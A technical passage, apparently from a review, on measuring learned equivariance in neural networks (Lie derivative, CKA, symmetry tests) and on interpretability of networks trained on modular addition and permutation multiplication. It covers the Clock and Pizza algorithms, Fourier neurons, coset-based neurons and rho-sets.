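For example, suppose f stretches points on a circle of radius 1 vertically by 10%, so f(x, y) = (x, 1.1y), and the output should rotate with the input. Rotating the input by a small angle t takes (x, y) to about (x − ty, y + tx). Applying f gives (x − ty, 1.1y + 1.1tx), and rotating back by t gives (x + 0.1ty, 1.1y + 0.1tx), up to terms in t². The Lie derivative is therefore (0.1y, 0.1x). Its squared length is 0.01 everywhere on the circle, and dividing by 2, the number of outputs, gives an LEE of 0.005,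 compared with zero without the stretch.

The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule. For a layer h followed by a layer f, the Lie derivative of the two together is (Lf)(h(x)) + df · Lh(x), where df is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). Each layer contributes its own error, which later layers enlarge or shrink, so researchers can trace where in a network the symmetry breaks.

### Which architectures came out more equivariant

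Gruver and colleagues compared 410 trained classifiers and found that, at equal accuracy, the translation errors of CNNs did not differ significantly from those of vision transformers or MLP-Mixers. One would expect CNNs to handle shifted images better than vision transformers, because CNNs apply the same filters everywhere, while transformers cut an image into patches and learn how to combine them. More accurate models had smaller translation errors, and larger models, more data and better training recipes reduced the error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. All of the architectures were less equivariant on new images than on training images, and less still on medical images unlike anything in training.

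CNNs lose their expected advantage largely because of aliasing, which occurs when a grid of pixels is too coarse for the pattern it samples. A row of ten pixels can represent waves of up to five cycles, so a wave of seven cycles gives the same pixel values as an upside-down wave of three. If the seven-cycle wave moves right by a small distance b, the three-cycle pattern that later layers receive moves left by 7b/3.

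Layers that shrink the feature maps cause aliasing, and so do the simple nonlinear functions that networks apply to each activation. For example, cutting off the negative half of a smooth wave creates corners, which contain high frequencies. Gruver and colleagues found that each layer's share of the equivariance error in the CNN ResNet-50 was almost the same for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which suggests a common cause. Tests that shift images by whole pixels miss much of the error from aliasing.

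Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured equivariance inside the networks and got a different ranking. They transformed the channels computed from the original image, correlated them with the channels computed from the transformed image, and took the highest correlation for each channel. The measure gave correct results on two small CNNs built by hand to be invariant or equivariant. Among six large models, the four CNNs were more equivariant to both shifts and rotations in the early and middle layers than the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer. After the final pooling step, which averages over locations, the vision transformer was the most rotation-equivariant, and the two CNNs with the highest rotation scores in the earlier layers had the lowest.

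The two results are compatible, because a network's output can be unaffected by rotation even if its intermediate layers do not represent rotations neatly. But six models is a small sample, and Bruintjes and colleagues used whole-pixel shifts, so their comparison provides little evidence about aliasing. They also found that narrower networks had higher translation scores. The measure itself is unlikely to explain this result, because it takes the best match among all channels, which should favour wide networks by giving them more chances of a lucky match.

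### Tests in which symmetry is the null hypothesis

Statisticians have formal tests for symmetry. Suppose the null hypothesis is that rotating photographs by quarter turns does not change their distribution. The test statistic T can be the average brightness of the upper halves minus that of the lower halves. After computing T on the original photographs, one rotates each photograph by a random number of quarter turns and recomputes T, repeating the rotation and recomputation B times. Each photograph needs its own random turn because turning all of them together gives only four distinct datasets, too few for the test ever to produce strong evidence. The usual formula for null models gives the group-randomization p-value, with the rotated sets as the null data. The label shuffle is the special case in which the group consists of all rearrangements of the labels.

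Photographs would fail this test because the sky is usually at the top, but what they show may still be independent of their rotation. This is a conditional symmetry, in which the distribution of the output given the rotated input matches the rotated distribution of the output given the original input. To test it, one can rotate every image to a standard orientation, record the rotation, and apply the same rotation to the output if it is also an image. If the symmetry holds, the resulting output does not depend on the recorded rotation among images with the same standard version. Shuffling the recorded rotations among images with nearly identical standard versions then provides the null distribution. In practice, it is difficult to find enough images that are so similar.

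*Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance* (Christie and Aston, 2022) describes an asymmetric variation test for an unknown function that researchers can observe only through noisy examples. The test requires a limit on how fast the function can change. It picks an example at random, transforms its input and output, and finds the recorded example whose input is nearest to the transformed input. If the function is equivariant, the two outputs should differ by no more than the limit allows for the distance between the inputs, plus noise. The test repeats this m times and counts how often the difference exceeds the allowance by more than a threshold t. If noise alone does so with probability at most p_t, then under the null hypothesis of equivariance, the chance of a given count or higher is at most the corresponding binomial probability with m trials and probability p_t, at least approximately.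 With m = 100 and p_t = 0.05, 12 or more excesses would give a p-value of about 0.004.

In simulations with 300 examples, the test almost always detected a missing symmetry. It also detected that handwritten digits such as 3 are not symmetric under reflection. A variant that needs only the general form of the limit, not its scale, had less power and rejected true symmetries slightly too often with 50 or fewer examples. Christie and Aston also suggest trying several thresholds and keeping the smallest p-value, which is risky without a correction for multiple testing.

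All of these tests can provide evidence against a symmetry, but a high p-value is only weak evidence for one, because it may result from too few examples or a statistic that is insensitive to the way the symmetry fails. For a trained network, however, a researcher can compute both f(gx) and ρ(g)f(x) for any image, and a single mismatch larger than rounding error disproves exact equivariance. Almost every trained network would fail this test, so it is more useful to measure how large the error is.

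An equivalence margin deals with both problems by reversing the hypotheses. The researcher decides in advance how large an error must be to matter, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true error is at least that large. Suppose the margin is a one-point change in accuracy when the images are rotated. Network A loses 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, and network B loses 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.1. In an ordinary test, the loss is significant for B but not for A. But the 90% confidence interval for A runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, well past the one-point margin, while the interval for B runs from 0.14 to 0.46. The evidence therefore supports invariance for practical purposes only in B. Lenc and Vedaldi used such a margin, without a confidence interval, when they accepted channels as invariant if classification performance fell by no more than 5%.

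### Calibration on networks with built-in symmetry

Before trusting a measure on an ordinary network, researchers can try it on one with an exact symmetry. Even then, the Lie derivative can report a large error if the researcher assumes the wrong output change. For example, the function f(x, y) = (x² − y², 2xy) doubles the angle of each point on the circle. It is exactly equivariant, since rotating the input by t rotates the output by 2t. If a researcher assumes that the output rotates by t, the LEE is 0.5, a hundred times the error of the slightly stretched circle.

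*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found the same failure in real networks. It compared a network built to be equivariant to all rotations of the plane with three ordinary networks, using point-cloud inputs. Its version of LEE divides the length of the Lie derivative by the length of the output. For both scores, lower should mean more equivariant.

| Network | LEE | 1 − CKA |
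|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Trained on rotated copies | 0.37 | 0.009 |
| Trained without rotated copies | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

LEE ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network scored well because its output hardly changed no matter how the input was transformed. Wrongly assuming how the output should change is less of a risk in the comparison of 410 classifiers, since a classifier's final answer should stay the same.

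The better score uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not require ρ(g). It compares the Gram matrix of the activations for a set of images with the Gram matrix for their rotated copies, after centring both. If the network is exactly equivariant and ρ(g) preserves lengths and angles, the two matrices are identical and CKA equals 1, so a lower value rules out this kind of equivariance. A value of 1 does not prove it, because comparing upright images with their quarter-turned copies does not test whether the same map takes the quarter-turn activations to the half-turn activations. Using CKA, Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on rotated copies made the final layers more equivariant in most tasks, though not in colouring black-and-white photographs.

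CKA can also miss equivariance errors. When Schlesinger and colleagues shrank the feature maps of an equivariant network without smoothing them first, aliasing raised the true equivariance error from 0.13 to 0.22, but CKA stayed above 0.999. Shuffling which rotated copy belonged to which image lowered CKA to about 0.07, so it was not high for every comparison. Aliasing had changed every activation a little but left the similarities between images, which CKA compares, almost intact.

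Amin (2026), in *Structure is in the zoom*, calibrated a measure based on the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a set of activations varies in. Amin recorded how fast this ratio grew as images were added one orientation at a time, and subtracted the growth for random subsets of the same sizes. The difference, called the shift, is positive if activations for different orientations vary in different directions. Amin tested the measure on a digit classifier that has exact symmetry under C4, the group of quarter turns, and averages over the four orientations to obtain invariant features.

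In the C4 network's three invariant layers, the rotation shifts were near zero, as they should be (0.000, 0.000 and −0.009). The measure could still detect structure in the last of these layers, where sorting the images by digit gave a shift of 0.047. In the layers before the averaging, where the C4 network is exactly equivariant, its rotation shifts were 0.014, 0.093 and 0.096, compared with 0.015, 0.092 and 0.068 for an ordinary CNN. The difference in the third layer is within the variation between random seeds. The measure can therefore detect whether a network has discarded orientation, but not whether it represents orientation equivariantly.

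*Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights* (Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi, 2026) describes a similar limitation in reading symmetry from the weights. The paper studies small networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its distance from the edge of a shape. These networks first convert the coordinates into the values of sine and cosine waves. A rotation of the shape can appear as an exact symmetry of the weights only if a single matrix turns the values at every point into the values at the rotated point.

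If the waves run along the horizontal and vertical axes, such a matrix exists for quarter turns, which swap the axes. None exists for a 120-degree turn, which would require slanted waves that the network does not have. The weights therefore cannot exactly show the threefold symmetry of an equilateral triangle, however accurately the network has learned the triangle. If the waves run along three axes 120 degrees apart, a matrix exists for 120-degree turns but not for quarter turns. If they run in random directions, one exists only for the half turn.

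The result also depends on the observable, the quantity the researcher computes from the weights. One observable that Chiba and colleagues used is the Gram matrix of the first layer's weights. A quarter turn can leave this matrix unchanged even if later layers treat the horizontal and vertical directions differently, so the matrix may show a symmetry that the learned shape does not have.

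## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition wraps around, as the months of the year do, so 5 + 9 = 2 modulo 12. To train a network on this task, researchers pick a modulus p, usually a prime, and feed in two integers a and b from 0 to p − 1. The network has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Addition modulo p is the operation of the cyclic group of order p.

A network that gets every sum modulo p right has learned the group's operation, so the only question is how it computes the sums. With weekdays in a language model, it is unclear whether the model uses a group at all. Researchers can also run the modular addition network on all p² inputs, and they know the irreps in advance. Over the real numbers, when p is an odd prime, these are the trivial irrep and (p − 1)/2 irreps that act as rotations of a plane, one for each frequency.

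Small networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, starts getting the other examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models, on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. It had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

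### Addition by waves

The network embeds each number as a vector with 128 entries, and an attention layer combines the vectors for a and b. The result goes through an MLP, a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The output is 113 logits, one score for each possible answer c.

Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the embedding over the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had non-negligible strength, and the later layers used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The embedding therefore places each number a on five circles, at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Smooth data favours the lowest frequencies, so smoothness can't explain these circles. On the circle with k = 52, for example, consecutive numbers are 166 degrees apart.

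For each frequency, the attention layer and the MLP combine the two angles through the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights then turn these two values into a score for each answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer. In group terms, the network multiplies the rotation matrices of a and b in each of five irreducible representations and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer c.

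With only one frequency, small errors could make the network choose a wrong answer. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn. For k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The sum of the five waves has a single clear peak at the correct answer.

### Tying the waves to behaviour

A sum of the five cosines, with one fitted coefficient each, explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. A network could get every answer right without fitting this sum so well. If the logits were 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, every frequency would be equally strong, and any five would explain only 9% of the variance.

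Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer less probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. The output weights use ten directions of the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing.

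Four networks trained with other random seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between seeds. Different frequencies are different irreps, so this is evidence against the strong form of universality but not the weak form.

Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to follow the circuit during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the final network's key frequencies remain in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was memorising without the waves. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was already switching to the waves, although test loss hardly moved. Test loss dropped only in the last phase, as weight decay, which shrinks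 the weights during training, removed the memorised solution.

Computing these measures requires knowing the final frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically apply such measures retroactively, and that Nanda and colleagues could not predict when grokking would happen. It also describes an explanation in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. This explanation correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising.

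### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with the same circular embeddings can add in two ways. For p = 59, they compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention, which weights a and b equally whatever their values.

They called the algorithm described above the Clock:

1. Place a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb.
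2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at angle w(a+b).
3. Give each answer c the logit cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but works inside it:

1. Place a and b on the circle as before.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle while keeping its distance from the centre, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).
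4. Give each answer c the logit |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

To compute 5 + 9 modulo 12 on a single circle with w = 30°, the Clock places the two numbers at 150° and 270°. It adds these angles to get 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of 2. The logit is 1 for 2 and 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3.

In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint of the two points is (−0.43, −0.25), which is half a radius from the centre at an angle of 210°. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the answer is again 2. But the factor |cos(30° × (5 − 9)/2)| is 0.5, so the logit for 2 is 0.5 and the logits for its neighbours are 0.43, which makes the correct answer's margin half as large as before.

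Modulo 12, all pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is on the rim, where the factor is 1. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is at the centre, where the factor is 0 and every answer gets the same logit. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is also at the centre, but they add up to 0, so a single Pizza circle can't solve either sum. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

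The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b, which attention can do because its weights depend on the input. With constant attention, the network can only add the embeddings before the MLP, but doubling the midpoint's angle requires little more than absolute values, which the MLP can compute as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For a midpoint (x, y), |x| − |y| approximates the first coordinate in step 3, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45° approximates the second. For 5 + 9 this gives (0.18, 0.35), at an angle of 63° instead of 60°, which is still closest to 2.

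### Classifying the networks

Zhong and colleagues used two metrics to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical and it scores 1, while the Clock generally scores lower. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, whose logits depend on that difference.

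| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

*The Clock and the Pizza* also kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. The 75% is not good evidence for the Clock. Even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance, because the two formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1.

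When Zhong and colleagues increased the strength of attention from constant to standard, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch, and a transformer eight times as wide as the default still learned the Pizza algorithm with standard attention.

The classification covers a minority of networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings, as did about 6–12% of deeper ones. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, some of which may be artefacts of PCA. The circularity test requires each of the first four principal components to match a single wave, but PCA can mix two waves of similar strength even if the network represents them separately.

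### The MLP as numerical integration

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues asked how the neurons in constant-attention networks double the angle in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). Earlier work had confirmed the doubling by running the MLP on every input, which does not explain how it happens.

They found that each neuron mostly responds to one frequency, with some phase φ, and adds to the logits a wave of the same frequency with phase 2φ. If the phases cover the circle, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

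∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The half-angle goes in and the full angle comes out, and the Pizza factor multiplies the whole sum.

In the main network, the actual error of this approximation was 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also derived upper limits on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair, but these limits were loose, at 48–70%. The phases were spread around the circle, but about as unevenly as if they had been placed at random: the gaps between neighbouring phases had a standard deviation of 0.049, close to their mean of 0.054.

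Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies for every neuron, and another 27 had mismatches in fewer than ten of their 512 neurons. In the 100 matching networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the circles. Neurons whose output phase was unrelated to their input phase would be evidence against the account, as would large gaps in the phases. The account describes individual neurons in one architecture and does not imply that different architectures compute in the same way.

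Yip and colleagues also found that the full logits of their supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons contain a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which favours the correct answer where the Pizza mechanism fails. For 4 + 10 modulo 12, for example, the Pizza factor is 0 and −cos(w(a−b)) is 1. A network can therefore use the Pizza mechanism and still produce logits that fit the Clock formula better.

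### An approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm. It is modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that remainders for divisors without common factors determine a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 65 that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6 and remainder 10 when divided by 11. The numbers that leave a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that all the cosets share.

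A wave can detect such a coset. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six steps, so it takes the same value on all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the wave takes only roughly the same value on numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such numbers, like c − 6, c and c + 6, an approximate coset. In their account, each neuron is active on one approximate coset, and neurons of several frequencies together narrow down the answer.

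The networks share an algorithmic template, though their neurons and weights can differ. The main evidence is that simple neurons fit the networks well. A simple neuron's input, before the ReLU, is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Across a grid of training settings for MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, simple neurons fitted the first layer with high R², and replacing the real neurons with the fits usually preserved full accuracy. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The apparent conflict with Nanda and colleagues, who fitted neurons with products of waves, arises because they fitted the values after the ReLU, which itself creates such products.

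McCracken and colleagues also proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the correct answer from the rest. For n = 59 and waves of height 1, their formula guarantees that with four random frequencies, the correct logit has at least a one-half probability of exceeding every other logit by at least 0.4. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically with n, except in the MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding. That network learns about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

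Neither finding is specific to remainders. Any algorithm that adds up cosines needs several frequencies, and a ReLU applied to one wave is always active on an arc of the circle, which the definition counts as an approximate coset whatever its length. The results for n = 66 are more specific, since all the architectures preferred frequencies that pick out exact cosets. But the exact theorem would need a complete set of such frequencies, and networks often learned only one, alongside others that don't divide the modulus. Accurate networks whose first-layer neurons don't follow single waves would count against the account, as would networks that don't prefer exact cosets for other composite moduli.

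### From a torus to a circle

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza architectures also have the same internal geometry. A pair (a, b) gives a point on each of two circles, and all such pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Modular addition maps this torus to a single circle of answers. They argue that the architectures compute this same map through different intermediate steps.

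Their argument starts from simple neurons. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). If φ = φ′, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every neuron of that frequency then depends only on the two coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, up to a factor of two, so the points fill a disc. If the phases φ and φ′ vary independently, the neurons depend on all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus. The disc is a flat projection of this torus. Under these assumptions, the points cannot form a Clock's circle before the MLP, so the claim depends on whether real neurons satisfy the assumptions.

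Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the MLP inputs for one frequency. In an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. With constant attention, a disc is almost guaranteed because the architecture adds the embeddings. Finding a disc is more informative with standard attention, which could have produced a circle.

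For a larger comparison, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most. The main text reports 703 trained networks in total, but the appendix reports 703 for each of four architectures. With either type of attention, a was close to b in most of these pairs, as expected if the phases are equal. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is zero if they are identical, was 0.03 between the two attention types and 0.17 to 0.20 between either of them and the side-by-side MLP. They also used persistent homology on 100 seeds per model, and found mostly discs in the first layer for both types of attention and circles or discs later. The discs they checked by hand in the logits were rings with holes too small for the method to detect.

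The small difference between the attention types was statistically significant, but there was no equivalence margin for judging whether it was negligible. The two types differed much more on Zhong and colleagues' metrics. The discrepancy was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity, which the appendix labels a very strong difference, although neither metric separated every pair of networks. According to the appendix, some neurons in standard-attention networks also contain a wave in a + b, which a Clock would compute before the MLP. The evidence supports a common geometry for most first-layer inputs, with standard attention adding a weak Clock-like part. A network with that wave in most of its first-layer neurons would be a counterexample.

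### Why training selects single waves

None of these accounts explains why training produces neurons with one frequency each. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive this result for a network with one hidden layer. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain every frequency. Under their assumptions, which include small initial weights and neurons that square their input, the frequencies within a neuron grow almost independently. How fast a frequency grows depends on its strength and on how close its output phase is to twice its input phase. A frequency that starts with an advantage in both grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the neuron, so the random initial weights determine which frequency the neuron ends up with.

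Their experiments used ReLU neurons, with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron ended up with one frequency and a doubled phase, the same relation that Yip and colleagues had found, and together the neurons covered all 11 frequencies. Spreading the phases evenly cancels most of the errors of individual neurons. With squaring neurons, averaging over all phases gives

½ cos(w(a+b−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a−c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b−c)).

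The sum over all frequencies has its highest peak at a + b and, when a and b differ, false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, but the network still picks the right answer. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern of single frequencies, aligned phases and even coverage for a generalised form of modular addition.

Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that, for every prime p of at least 5, a single neuron doesn't always settle on one wave. In the counterexample, a ReLU neuron starts active only for the pair (0, 0), with output weights that favour wrong answers. Training reduces its activity until it switches off for good, and its final weights contain every frequency in an equal share of 2/(p − 1), or 1.8% for p = 113. Starting points near this one behave similarly,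 so the outcome has a positive probability under random initial weights. An appendix that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana revised adds an example of a neuron that stays active but memorises one entry of the addition table.

The counterexample limits what can be proved about every neuron. It doesn't contradict the results for whole networks, since it has no weight decay and a single neuron can't learn the addition table. It also relies on the ReLU being exactly zero for negative inputs, and the question remains open for smooth activation functions that are always positive.

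## Networks trained to multiply permutations

In a non-abelian group, some irreps are matrices that no change of coordinates can reduce to single waves. The usual test case is S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. A network receives two permutations g and h and must output gh, which applies h first and then g.

Three teams studied the same small architecture on this task and gave three different explanations of how it works. It has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the S5 networks below. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left input g to a number that depends on the right input h, then applies a ReLU. Its output weights then pass the result to the 120 logits.

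S5 has seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Apart from the trivial irrep, the important ones here are the sign irrep (+1 for even permutations, −1 for odd ones) and the two of dimension 4. The standard irrep permutes the entries of five-number vectors that sum to zero. The sign-standard irrep does the same and also multiplies by −1 if the permutation is odd.

### Multiplying matrices and taking a trace

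Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks do for any group what the Clock does for rotations:

1. Turn g and h into the matrices ρ(g) and ρ(h) of an irrep.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(gh).
3. Give each answer c the logit tr ρ(ghc⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix.

The trace is largest for the identity matrix, so the correct answer c = gh gets the highest logit. For the standard irrep, the trace is one less than the number of objects that gh and c send to the same place. The correct answer therefore scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

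In the main network, the traces for the sign and standard irreps explained 85% of the variance in the logits. The standard irrep accounted for 93% of the variance in the input weights, compared with about 13% expected for a random function on S5, and the sign irrep accounted for the other 7%. Removing the standard irrep's ρ(gh) from the hidden activations raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Removing the parts that depend on g alone or h alone had no effect.

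The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker. In the neurons devoted to the standard irrep, ρ(gh) explained only 11% of the variance in the activations, while terms that depend on g alone or h alone explained 77%. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices ρ(gh) from the activations almost perfectly, but they had first projected the activations onto functions built from the entries of those matrices. A close match was therefore nearly guaranteed as long as every entry was present. They also did not explain how ReLUs could multiply two 4×4 matrices.

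### Neurons that are constant on cosets

Stander and colleagues trained the same networks and looked at the neurons' values before the ReLU. Most neurons' left and right inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

The simplest example is a neuron that uses the sign of each permutation. Its left input is +1 if g is even and −1 if g is odd, and its right input is −1 if h is even and +1 if h is odd. The sum is 2 if g is even and h is odd, −2 if g is odd and h is even, and 0 otherwise. The ReLU outputs 2 in the first case and 0 in the others, so the neuron detects one of the two ways in which gh can be odd. A neuron with both inputs negated detects the other.

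Other neurons depend on where a single object moves. The worked example in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* uses H1 and H5, the subgroups of permutations that fix place 1 and place 5, respectively. The right input depends on which left coset of H5 contains h, that is, on the place j to which h moves the object in place 5. The left input depends on which right coset of H1 contains g, that is, on the place k from which g moves an object to place 1.

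| Value of k or j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left input, from k | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right input, from j | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is 2(j − k). It is zero exactly when j = k, which means gh moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Otherwise, either this neuron or its mirror image with reversed signs is active and favours the answers that do not make that move. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and ruling out every wrong move leaves only one permutation.

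A network that compares cosets also produces logits that resemble traces. The permutations gh and c share one coset for every object they send to the same place, and the trace is the number of those objects minus one. A correlation between logits and traces therefore can't distinguish a network that multiplies matrices from one that compares cosets.

To measure how well a neuron's input f fits the cosets of a subgroup H, Stander and colleagues used the statistic

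C_H(f) = Σ Var(f within a coset) / Var(f),

where the sum runs over all cosets of H. For each neuron they tried the subgroups of S5, of which there are 156, and kept the lowest score. One neuron settled on a subgroup of 20 elements, which has six cosets. If its values had nothing to do with the cosets, the score would be close to 6. It was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 0.00001 after 130,000. Searching through many subgroups lowers the score a little by chance, but not to that level.

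Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6 (the permutations of six objects), more than 99% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the S5 networks and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two.

Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, where it is just multiplication by ±1. They also found that the average correlation between output weights was 0.81 for neurons with the same coset and about zero for neurons with different but related subgroups, such as H1 and H2. Neurons in the second group often use the same irrep despite this lack of correlation.

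### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues found a structure that includes both the irreps and the cosets. A ρ-set is any set of vectors that the matrices of an irrep ρ permute. For example, the standard irrep of S5 permutes five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, much as the two-dimensional irrep for three objects permutes the corners of a triangle.

Each neuron uses two vectors u and v from a ρ-set, and all the neurons in a circuit share a third vector p. Up to scale,

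- the left input is uᵀρ(g)p,
- the right input is −pᵀρ(h)v,
- the output weight for answer c is −uᵀρ(c)v.

The neuron for H1 and H5 has exactly this form. Its p is the column (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), u is the vector for place 1, and v is the vector for place 5. The left input is then the k-th entry of p, and the right input is the negative of its j-th entry.

A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair (u, v), so the logit for c is

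f(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU[uᵀρ(g)p − pᵀρ(h)v].

Since ρ only permutes the vectors, replacing u by ρ(g)u and v by ρ(h⁻¹)v changes the order of the terms but not their sum:

f(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(g⁻¹ch⁻¹)v · ReLU[pᵀu − pᵀv].

The inputs g and h and the candidate answer c now appear only in the combination q = g⁻¹ch⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = gh. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance. Multiplying g on the left or h on the right by a group element moves each answer's logit to that answer multiplied by the same element on the same side. The correct answer's logit therefore exceeds the next highest by the same margin for every pair of inputs, unlike in the Pizza algorithm.

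For the standard irrep, the logit simplifies, up to a constant, to −Σ ReLU(p_{q(n)} − p_n), where n runs over the five places. With p = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the correct answer gets 0. An answer for which q swaps places 1 and 2 gets −2, and one for which q swaps places 1 and 5 gets −8. The trace would give these two wrong answers the same logit, so the logits of wrong answers can distinguish this circuit from the one Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

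### How the three accounts fit together

A neuron input of the form uᵀρ(g)p is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to a single irrep. It is also constant on cosets of the subgroup that leaves u fixed. Wu and colleagues proved the converse, that any function that belongs to one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a non-trivial subgroup must have this form.

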